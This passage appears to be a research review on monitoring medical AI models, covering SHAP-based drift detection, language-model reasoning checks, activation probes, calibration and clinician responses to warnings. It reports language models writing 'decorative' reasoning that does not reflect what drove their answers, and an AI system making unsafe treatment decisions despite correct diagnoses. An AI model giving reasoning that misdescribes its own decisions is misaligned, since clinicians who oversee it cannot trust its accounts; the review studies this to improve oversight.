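Suppose a sepsis model receives each patient's potassium level but gives it no weight. The laboratory changes its analyser, and the average reading rises from 4.0 to 4.5. An input monitor would raise an alarm, but an attribution monitor would not, because potassium's SHAP value stays at zero. No alarm is needed, since the change cannot affect the model's outputs. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this advantage of attribution monitoring with 50,000 artificial cases in which they shifted a variable unrelated to the outcome. However, an attribution monitor would lose the advantage if it used a version of SHAP that can give credit to a variable the model ignores.

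The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model gives a 50% risk of sepsis to patients who have both a fever and low blood pressure, and a 10% risk to everyone else. Half of the reference patients have each sign, and the two signs occur independently. Half of the new patients also have each sign, but the signs always occur together.

| Signs | Share of reference patients | Share of new patients | Predicted risk | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of blood pressure |
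|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 50% | 50% | +15 | +15 |
| Fever only | 25% | 0% | 10% | +5 | −15 |
| Low blood pressure only | 25% | 0% | 10% | −15 | +5 |
| Neither | 25% | 50% | 10% | −5 | −5 |

Fever is as common as before, but its average SHAP value rises from 0 to 5 points. A logistic regression trained on the two signs cannot separate the groups (AUROC 0.5), while one trained on the SHAP values reaches 0.625. But simpler monitors would also detect the change. The predicted risks alone give the same 0.625, because the average risk rises from 20% to 30%. A decision tree trained on the signs would reach 0.75, because none of the new patients has only one sign.

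Mougan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a model that had learned to multiply two variables. When they raised the correlation between the variables from 0 to 0.2, tests on each variable separately found no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The p-values were this small largely because each group had 50,000 cases. In theory, the average SHAP value moved by only about a fifth of its standard deviation. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* also found, using real X-rays, that detection depends heavily on the number of images. A busy hospital that relied on p-values would eventually get alarms for trivial changes.

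In another of their examples, a model adds two variables. At first one ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and then they swap ranges. The sums have the same distribution as before, so an output monitor detects nothing, while the attributions clearly change. The correct answer is still the sum of the two variables, so the model is as accurate as before, and the change the detector found is real but harmless.

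Attributions can also stay the same when a harmful change occurs. Suppose that 40% of patients with a lactate of 4 used to develop organ failure, and that earlier antibiotics have reduced this to 20%. If the patients' data at the time of prediction look the same as before, the model still predicts 40%, and the SHAP values don't change because they depend only on those data and a fixed model. Researchers call it concept shift when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of performance.

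They also tried the detector on American census data. They trained a model on people in California in 2014 to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, and compared its attributions with those for 2018. The attributions had changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. This ordering is sensible, but the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost.

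### An emergency department during the pandemic

The sudden change that COVID-19 brought to a real hospital provides a better test. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a model that predicts which emergency patients at Southampton General Hospital will need admission. They trained it on 40,309 pre-pandemic visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 later pre-pandemic visits to 0.826 on 4,726 visits during the pandemic.

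The researchers tracked the SHAP values week by week. SHAP values tend to grow when sicker patients arrive, because the predicted risks move further from the average. So the researchers divided the size of each value by the total size of all the values for that patient, to get each variable's share of the explanation. The shares of respiration rate and mode of arrival rose around the start of the pandemic, while those of the patient's complaint and number of other illnesses fell. Because the shares must add up to 1, some of these falls may only reflect the rises.

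In the first weeks of March 2020, patients' behaviour had already changed, but the model's weekly AUROC had not measurably fallen. Duckworth and colleagues conclude that tracking attributions could prompt retraining before performance drops much.

An alarm on respiration rate would likely have gone off falsely in December 2019. The variable's share rose then too, probably because of influenza, while the model's performance stayed stable. The researchers suggest that such a signal might help a hospital prepare for a wave of viral illness, but that is a different purpose from detecting a failing model. Simple counts also revealed the pandemic, as fewer patients walked in and a larger proportion needed admission, so the study does not show that a hospital needed SHAP to notice it.

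*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a more direct signal for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. The researchers used SHAP to explain the size of the model's error instead of its prediction, and plotted the results over time. The plot revealed a change in procedures for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, so they went back to the hospital to look for causes. This method shows which variables are making the predictions worse, but only once the true outcomes are known. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but confirming a diagnosis can take weeks.

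### Large drops in performance with stable attributions

In September 2026, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, reported a more direct comparison of attributions and performance. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on artificial data and on public data about subjects such as consumer spending and crime. They then added noise to the test data and checked whether the variables with the largest average SHAP values had changed. These are four of their results:

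| Data and model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Top three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | Same variables, same order |
| Consumer spending, XGBoost | 0.854 | 0.795 | Same variables, same order |
| Consumer spending, random forest | 0.870 | 0.866 | Same variables, different order |
| Crime in US communities, random forest | 0.902 | 0.811 | Only one of the three remained |

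An alarm for any change in the top three variables would have caught the failing crime model. It would have missed the large drops in performance for the artificial data and the XGBoost spending model, and it would have gone off for the random forest on spending data, whose performance had hardly changed. Looking at more variables would not have helped much with the artificial data, where the top five also kept their order and only one of the top ten dropped out.

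Another experiment added noise to age and race in COMPAS, the dataset about criminal defendants. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Age was not among the top five variables by SHAP value before or after the noise was added, so an auditor who checked only that list would not have seen a problem.

These results are stronger evidence against using ranked lists than against using attributions in general. SHAP values can change considerably without changing the order of the variables, and a classifier trained on all the values might detect this. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several signals and starting an audit if any one of them changes. Their system raised an alert in all 22 conditions they tested, including one in which the AUROC fell by only 0.0001. The data had changed in every condition, so the false alarm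 rate is unknown, and they acknowledge that frequent alerts could tire users. None of the data came from medicine.

Another of their signals estimates performance from the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, predictions made with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time, so its average confidence gives its expected accuracy. This estimate stayed steady for the random forest on spending data and fell for the crime model, as it should have. But the estimate relies on good calibration, which may deteriorate at a new hospital.

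Chapagai and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study by Mamun and colleagues in which the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable when a model was applied to outside data, while its calibration worsened. An alarm based on that share would probably have missed the problem. The stable heatmaps could have made things worse if clinicians had taken them as a sign that they could trust the model's probabilities.

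Changes in calibration can also differ between diseases. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, a change of dataset raised one network's average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.100 to 0.181 for fluid around the lungs, but the effect varied across diseases, so an overall average could hide it. A single alarm for the whole model could not show clinicians which probabilities to distrust. The direction of a change in attributions would not identify them either, since enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others in the three-site X-ray study.

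### Estimating the harm without true diagnoses

A more useful alarm would estimate how much damage a change has done. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE). It first matches each new case with its most likely counterpart among the reference cases, choosing the matches to minimize the total difference between the groups. It then replaces some of the new values with the old ones and calculates how much each variable's shift contributed to the change in performance.

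Suppose new equipment gives higher readings for lactate and temperature. A patient's predicted risk of sepsis would be 30% with the old readings, 45% with only the lactate shifted, 30% with only the temperature shifted and 50% with both. Averaging each shift's effect over the two orders in which they can be added attributes 17.5 of the 20 extra percentage points to lactate and 2.5 to temperature. This calculation compares the patient with an estimate of the same patient before the shift, rather than with an average patient as an ordinary SHAP value does. XPE applies the same calculation to an estimate of the model's error. If lactate accounts for nearly all of the estimated increase in error, the hospital can check the lactate analyser before it pays for retraining.

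Decker and colleagues report that XPE outperformed several alternatives on images, audio and tabular data with simulated problems such as failing hardware. But no method can estimate performance without true answers unless it makes assumptions about what kinds of change can occur. XPE also depends on good matches. If the new patients are sicker, matching them with healthier reference patients could make a real change in health look like a measurement error.

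Monitoring a model's outputs alone may be enough to detect many harmful changes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated deploying a model that predicts deaths within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor compared the model's outputs with those for reference patients, without using true outcomes or attributions. At one hospital, it detected changes in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. When the researchers checked the outcomes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases had fallen by 0.12.

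The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. During the pandemic, retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift improved the model's performance. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a change in attributions alone, because the researchers compared the alarms with later outcomes. They did not test whether an attribution monitor would have caught more harmful changes or raised fewer false alarms.

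### Monitoring in live use

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, has monitored in live use. The model predicts which patients with chronic illnesses are at risk of hospitalisation so that nurses can contact them. In mid-2023, a monitor on the model's inputs detected a shift in lactate dehydrogenase, a blood marker of tissue damage.

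Clalit then estimated the shift's effect on risk scores by running the model with and without a correction. After 18 months, the uncorrected shift would have changed the score by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%. The effect was small partly because the model gave this variable little importance. Attributions could show a hospital which input alarms concern variables that matter to the model, but running the model with and without the correction estimated the shift's effect more directly.

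Other monitoring systems for medical images also rely mainly on inputs and outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes systems that track scanner information, predicted probabilities and compressed representations of the images, and notes that few reports cover monitoring in routine operation. Decker and colleagues note that Amazon's and Google's machine-learning platforms both offer tools for monitoring attributions, so hospitals could already buy them. They add that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals worse performance.

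None of these sources describes a hospital or device maker monitoring attributions in live clinical use, or provides data on whether doing so makes patients safer. A hospital could start to collect such data by recording inputs, outputs and attributions together, without acting on the attribution alarms. Once it had the true diagnoses, it could count how many harmful changes each monitor had detected, how early, and how many investigations had found nothing wrong.

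## Can a language model's reasoning or internal states serve as warnings?

The models discussed so far return a label or a number, and a separate method computes the explanation. A language model produces text, so it can write both the diagnosis and the reasons for it. A vision-language model can do the same when given an image and a question. Models often write their reasoning before the answer, and researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. It does not necessarily describe the computation that led to the answer, even though it reads like a doctor's notes.

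For example, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B an exam question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose the same drug and its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness. A clinician who read only the reasoning could not have known that the question had changed.

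### Repeating or rewording the case

Software can give a language model the same case several times, or reword the case without changing its medical meaning, and then compare the diagnoses or the reasons. The reasons may differ even when the diagnoses agree. For example, the model might diagnose sepsis in all five runs, but give the patient's lactate as the reason in three and a recent operation in the other two.

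Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, compared answers. They took 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had an AI model reword each one in ten ways. Other models checked that each version implied the original and the reverse, and a clinician reviewed the results. This left 1,761 rewordings, which they gave to 16 fairly small language models. For a question $p$ with a set of rewordings $V(p)$, a model's sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change its answer $M$:

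$$\text{sensitivity}(p) = \frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p' \in V(p)} \mathbf{1}\bigl[M(p') \neq M(p)\bigr]$$

If three of nine rewordings change the answer, the sensitivity is 0.33. Each question has one correct option, so when two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. But a model can also make the same mistake every time, so matching answers may still be wrong.

Several studies suggest that this happens often enough to matter. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* tested models on electrocardiograms and found that the most accurate model was the least consistent between runs, while the least accurate was the most consistent. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* compared diagnostic reasoning on licensing-exam questions with reasoning on real patients whose diseases had been hard to diagnose, and found that scores varied less for the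 real patients. One explanation the paper offers is that the model had no memorised pattern for these cases and fell back on generic reasoning. If so, stable reasons would be a poor sign that a case is easy.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a relationship between consistency and vulnerability to known medical mistakes across models, but not within a single model. A hospital might therefore use consistency to help choose a model, but could not use it to identify which diagnoses are risky.

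*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) found that agreement between repeated answers helped to identify errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 exam questions ten times, and the agreement among its answers predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.804. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, but they also allow a majority vote, which raised accuracy on separate test questions by 7.4 percentage points. This result concerns answers, and does not show that comparing the written reasons would add anything.

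### Changing the evidence

If a model's reasoning cites a fact, software can delete or alter that fact and run the case again. An unchanged answer might mean that the model never used the fact, or that the remaining evidence was enough to support the same answer. For example, a patient with chest pain, an abnormal electrocardiogram and a raised troponin would probably still receive a diagnosis of heart attack if any one of the three were missing. The test is more informative if the software removes all the cited evidence at once, or checks whether the reasoning changes as well as the answer.

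Xu and colleagues ran both checks on 11 models whose reasoning they could read. They altered a patient's age or sex, reversed a statement such as "reports fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". They recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The percentages below are calculated from the figures they report.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
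|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues may be too harsh in treating the 72.9% as cases in which the reasoning was disconnected from the evidence. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions, and in 98.5% of them the original answer was still defensible. A model could have considered the new detail, correctly decided that it made no difference, and left it out of its written reasoning.

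Two further tests support the researchers' view. In the first, the researchers deleted or altered steps in the reasoning and let each model continue, and the median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. In the second, they asked for an answer without any reasoning, which also made little difference to the typical model's accuracy. The written steps were therefore mostly unnecessary for getting these questions right. But the models still had the question and could have worked out the answer again, so the tests do not prove that the original reasoning played no part. Most of the models were small, and the largest, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best.

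The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which means that it also misdescribes what drove the answer. A decorative explanation could still help a clinician check a diagnosis.

A model that reacts more to changes is not necessarily safer. Meditron-7B had the lowest share of cases in the bottom-left cell, at 26%, but it was also the least accurate model. In 52.5% of its cases, the answer changed although the reasoning did not mention the new detail. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) also found that strongly misleading evidence lowered the accuracy of final diagnoses by up to 26.7 percentage points, and that models remained vulnerable to it even after they had received enough evidence for the correct diagnosis.

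Removing the evidence can be more useful for testing a whole model than for checking individual diagnoses. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. One of them, LLaVA-Rad, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. An alarm for unchanged answers would go off for nearly every patient, so it could not identify the wrong diagnoses, but it would show the hospital that the model barely uses the X-ray.

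Training can change how much a model depends on its evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a model that looks up medical evidence before it answers. When the researchers replaced that evidence with irrelevant text, a version trained only to reach correct answers lost 5.18 percentage points of accuracy. A version also trained to use the evidence faithfully lost 16.62 points, falling from 75.12% to 58.50%. The evidence cited by the second version better explains its answers, but evidence can affect an answer and still be wrong.

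### Reading the internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on a model's internal activations. To build one, the developer runs many cases through the model, records the activations at one layer, labels each case and fits the classifier. The labels determine what the probe can warn about.

Hao and Floresca (October 2026) used probes in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* to study what vision-language models do as an image gets worse. They began with images a model had classified correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until each image was black. At each step the model could choose a diagnosis or "I don't know". Of the three models they tried, only MedGemma had enough correct answers to study.

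They trained the probes to predict whether MedGemma committed to an answer or abstained, at the level of damage where its share of confident, correct answers had fallen to what it would score by always giving the same answer. They tested each of MedGemma's 34 layers, and also used the training data to choose a layer before scoring the probe on other cases. The ranges cover four random versions of the noise.

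| Images and damage | AUROC at layer 0 | Layers with AUROC above 0.9 | AUROC with the chosen layer | AUROC from the true class alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, noise | 0.759–0.826 | 16–24 | 0.895–0.953 | 0.550–0.630 |
| Retina, blur | 0.842 | 21 | 0.994 | 0.768 |
| Radiology, noise | 0.477–0.652 | 19 | 0.966–0.970 | 0.581–0.626 |
| Radiology, blur | 0.739 | 0 | 0.896 | 0.576 |

These AUROCs are far higher than those of most signals for wrong diagnoses, but they measure how well a probe detects whether the model commits to an answer or abstains. With noisy retinal images, MedGemma abstained 90 times and gave 166 answers, of which 97 were wrong and 69 were right. A perfect probe for commitment would put all 166 answers in the same group, so it could not separate the wrong ones from the right ones. It would also add little for the hospital, since the output already shows whether the model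 abstained.

On a third set of images, of skin lesions, MedGemma gave an answer for all 346 images at the chosen level of noise, and 64% of the answers were wrong. Hao and Floresca could not train a probe on this set because the model never abstained.

The probe would be more useful if it gave an early warning, but its early predictions were weaker. It predicted later abstention with AUROCs of 0.713 to 0.825 from activations on the undamaged image, and 0.991 to 1.000 from activations taken just before the answer letter, when the model has almost produced its answer. Abstention also depended on the order of the options. With a black retinal image, MedGemma always abstained in the original order and never did when the researchers moved the "I don't know" option. The probe may therefore partly reflect the layout of the question.

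Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained a probe on a label closer to patient safety, namely physicians' judgments of which of 400 patient cases needed urgent attention. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases (45%), while the probe on its activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They conclude that the model contains information it fails to act on, and suggest using a probe to send such cases to a person.

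The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The program that read the model's answers missed some warnings because of their wording, and a better version raised the share of dangerous cases flagged to 73%. The data may also have made the probe's task too easy. Physicians had invented half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 dangerous ones but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real ones would therefore detect dangerous cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Testing the probe on the real messages alone would be fairer, but they included only 12 dangerous cases.

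Basu and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separated the dangerous cases the model had caught from those it had missed, with an AUROC of 0.814. This is closer to a warning of error, but they calculated the direction from the same 144 cases they tested it on, so the figure may be too high. Changing the activations to correct the model worked less well. The strongest version of the best method corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

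### Comparing probes with confidence

Liu trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right, so it can be compared directly with other warnings from the same model, such as token uncertainty and stated confidence. Token uncertainty comes from the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text, and stated confidence is a percentage the model writes when asked.

| Signal | AUROC on training questions | AUROC on test questions |
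|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.804 | not reported |
| Probe | 0.716 | 0.610 |
| Stated confidence | not reported | 0.635 |
| Best measure of token uncertainty | 0.530 | 0.569 |

Liu calculated the probe's training AUROC on questions held out from fitting, yet the AUROC still fell on the test questions. Liu attributes most of the fall to a change in how randomly the model chose its words. The probe performed better than token uncertainty but no better than stated confidence. However, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 63.2% when Liu asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. When the 40% of test answers that the probe rated least reliable were withheld, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points that still left more than a quarter of the accepted answers wrong.

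Language models differ greatly in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In the rewording study, Qwen 2.5 3B had an average confidence of 90% on one set of questions but answered 40% of them correctly. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an average confidence of 62% and an accuracy of 66%. Alkaeed and colleagues also found that changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers. Once images were badly damaged, many of MedGemma's wrong answers also had low uncertainty, including 78.5% of those for heavily blurred skin images.

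Part of the problem may be that a language model assigns probabilities to text, and the same diagnosis can be written in many ways. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a medical vision-language model to give a probability for each possible decision in a list, and compared it with a version of the same model that wrote its answers as text.

| Task | Calibration error, written answers | Calibration error, direct probabilities |
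|---|---|---|
| Choosing a class | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Finding diseases on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Estimating a measurement | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all four tasks. But Bernhardt and colleagues showed with simulated models that better calibration does not necessarily make errors easier to find. On a measure of how well confidence separated right from wrong decisions, written answers and direct probabilities scored similarly for choosing a class (0.094 and 0.086), and written answers scored higher for chest X-rays. Tang and Chen's result supports asking for probabilities directly, but the change of format may not explain the whole improvement in calibration, because they had to reconstruct probabilities for the written answers and gave the direct-probability version more detailed training.

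### Unsafe decisions before a correct diagnosis

All of these warnings concern a single answer, but hospital care depends on a series of decisions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues audited such series in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (November 2026), using 300 cases from a Chinese hospital, an American hospital database and a public set of written cases. They replayed each case in stages, and at each stage they gave an AI system only the evidence available by then. The system recommended tests, treatments and whether to discharge the patient. Physicians and other clinically trained reviewers rated a sample of 300 complete series for potential harm.

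| Source | Series with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially unsafe decision |
|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% |
| American database | 76.2% |
| Public cases | 39.6% |

"Unsafe" here means that following the advice could have caused moderate or severe harm. No patient was treated on that advice, and a doctor might have rejected it. The reviewers often disagreed about harm. They also knew the final diagnosis, which can make earlier mistakes look more obvious than they were, although they were told to judge each decision only on the evidence available at the time. Even allowing for these limitations, an accurate final diagnosis was a poor guide to safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial language model, reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its series at the Chinese hospital, but 35.2% of those series included a potentially unsafe decision.

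A warning that predicts only whether the final diagnosis is wrong would miss these cases even if it worked perfectly. To catch them, a warning would have to assess each recommendation as the system makes it, including what the system leaves out. At the Chinese hospital, the most common failure was not recommending an urgent action. Omissions are a particular problem for warnings based on explanations, because the model may give sound reasons for one drug but fail to recommend another that the patient needs. A checklist of urgent actions for the suspected disease might catch such omissions more directly.

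Chen and colleagues also tested how the AI system responds to correction by returning to the first error in 150 series and giving it different kinds of feedback. Telling it only that its decision had been rejected fixed 24.8% of the errors by the next stage, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But a new, unrelated unsafe decision followed within two stages in 30.2% of the series with a full explanation, compared with 19.7% after a simple rejection. The researchers suggest that the system kept following the correction after new evidence had made it out of date. A hospital would therefore need to keep checking a case after correcting the error that first raised an alarm.

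Automating those checks with another language model would create many false alarms. The model that Chen and colleagues used as a judge rated 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physicians' standard. Even if the judge had caught every unsafe decision, more than half of its alarms would have been false.

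## Do clinicians make better decisions when they are warned?

A warning protects a patient only if the clinician who sees it makes a better decision. Clinicians may ignore an accurate warning, or react to it by rejecting correct advice. Most experiments have tested the simpler question of whether clinicians notice a bad output when the software shows them its explanation.

### When the explanation is on the screen

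The largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing it. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model built to be systematically biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see image explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

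| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have done slight harm or a fair amount of good. Even at the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would remain.

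The clinicians had enough information to notice the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is a good argument for having a program measure explanations, since it would detect a heatmap centred on the wrong tissue. But the researchers had planted this bias. In the three-site X-ray study, where the networks made their own errors, most heatmaps for wrong flags stayed on the chest, so a program would have detected little wrong with them.

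Explanations also added little for neurosurgeons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and if every surgeon read every scan, it was about 7 of 875 readings. The surgeons always saw the heatmaps last, so some of that gain may come from looking at the scan again. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of an explanation, 31% were wrong.

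*Proto-Caps* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of how explanations can both help and mislead clinicians. Its model grades lung nodules by scoring visual features, such as how spiky the margin is, and shows a similar nodule from the training data for each feature. Six radiologists diagnosed nodules using the prediction alone, the prediction with feature scores, or the prediction with both scores and example images. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may be why the explanations were so persuasive.

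Gallée and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's malignancy grade was correct from whether its feature scores were correct, and their predictions were right 94.1% of the time. But the malignancy grade was itself correct, to within one point on a five-point scale, in 93.1% of cases. If they counted correctness the same way in both calculations, always predicting "correct" would have been almost as accurate. They suggest that in practice the software should give no output unless the radiologist appears to have missed a cancer, which would require the radiologist to enter a diagnosis first.

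In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when explanations were added to the AI's predictions. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant, although only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

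Warnings may fail partly because clinicians don't pay enough attention to them. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians looked at the explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even though people had designed those explanations by hand. During the pandemic, an emergency department gave 45 physicians a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses at all.

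Two small studies in the same review got better results by having clinicians compare alternatives. One gave 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. If these results hold up, prompting clinicians to consider a second diagnosis may work better than showing them a number or another heatmap.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

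Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A warning meant to reduce one can increase the other, so it matters which is more common.

*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) measured both. Readers assessed 192 patients, then reviewed an AI system's output and assessed them again, making 800 assessments in total.

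| | Reader accuracy before seeing the output | Reader accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (536 assessments) | 55.2% | 70.0% |
| Model wrong (264 assessments) | 38.6% | 29.9% |

In 102 assessments, the reader was right at first and the model was wrong. The reader switched to the model's answer in 24 of them (23.5%), which is over-reliance. In another 240, the model was right and the reader had chosen something else. The reader adopted the model's answer in 94 of these, leaving 146 cases of under-reliance.

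Accuracy over the 800 assessments would have risen by 3 percentage points if clinicians had avoided all 24 harmful switches, and by 18 if they had accepted correct advice in the 146 assessments where they did not follow it. A warning that only makes clinicians more sceptical would therefore target the smaller loss here and might increase the larger one. A good warning signal could still reduce both if clinicians learned to place more trust in outputs without a warning.

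The readers were not very good at telling right advice from wrong by themselves. When they disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer 39.2% of the time when it was right and 30.2% of the time when it was wrong. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the analysis was exploratory. The balance between wrongly following the model and wrongly rejecting it will also depend on the reader and the model. These readers started with low accuracy and had much to gain from the model, whereas an expert using a mediocre model would have more to lose from following it.

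### When the system withholds its answer

The strongest response to a suspicious output is for the software to hide it and leave the case to the clinician, which is called deferral. Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral by simulation, assuming that clinicians will decide as they would have without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states, again using patients with acute respiratory failure.

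The researchers prepared 45 cases from real hospital records. Several physicians had reviewed each record to establish the true causes, and each cause had a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. The AI model gave each condition a separate score from 0 to 100.

Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions for the remaining six patients, and 134 to see a version that withheld some of them. For three of these six patients, the model had made at least one prediction that the researchers classified as potentially harmful. The second group saw a message in place of each withheld prediction, saying that the model was deferring to them, but could still see the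 predictions for the other conditions. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

These are the results for the potentially harmful predictions:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
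| Needed treatments that clinicians omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions clearly made clinicians' decisions worse, and withholding those predictions undid part of the harm. Clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments, but for every 100 treatments that patients needed, they still omitted about 11 more than they did without AI. Omitting treatment may be the worse mistake here, since delaying antibiotics for a severe infection can be dangerous.

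Clinicians' rate of omission was almost the same when the system deferred (42%) as when it gave wrong advice (41%). A hospital that already shows every prediction would therefore add few omissions by withholding the wrong ones, and would avoid some unnecessary treatment. In a hospital without AI, however, introducing a system that sometimes defers could add omissions in those cases.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the visible predictions may have drawn their attention, so that a patient with "heart failure: likely" on the screen seemed to need no further diagnosis. Hiding all the predictions for a patient whenever one is suspect would test the second explanation. An earlier study of wildlife conservation found that deferral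 reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. In that study, people saw either the whole AI output or none of it.

Experience with decision-support tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools in practice, accuracy fell by 9 points with wrong predictions and recovered completely when the system withheld them, and omissions were 2 points above the unaided rate. The other 181 lost 12 points and recovered 3, and their omissions were 13 points above the unaided rate. But the researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Training clinicians in what a withheld prediction means might have the same effect as experience, though nobody in this study received more than a short introduction.

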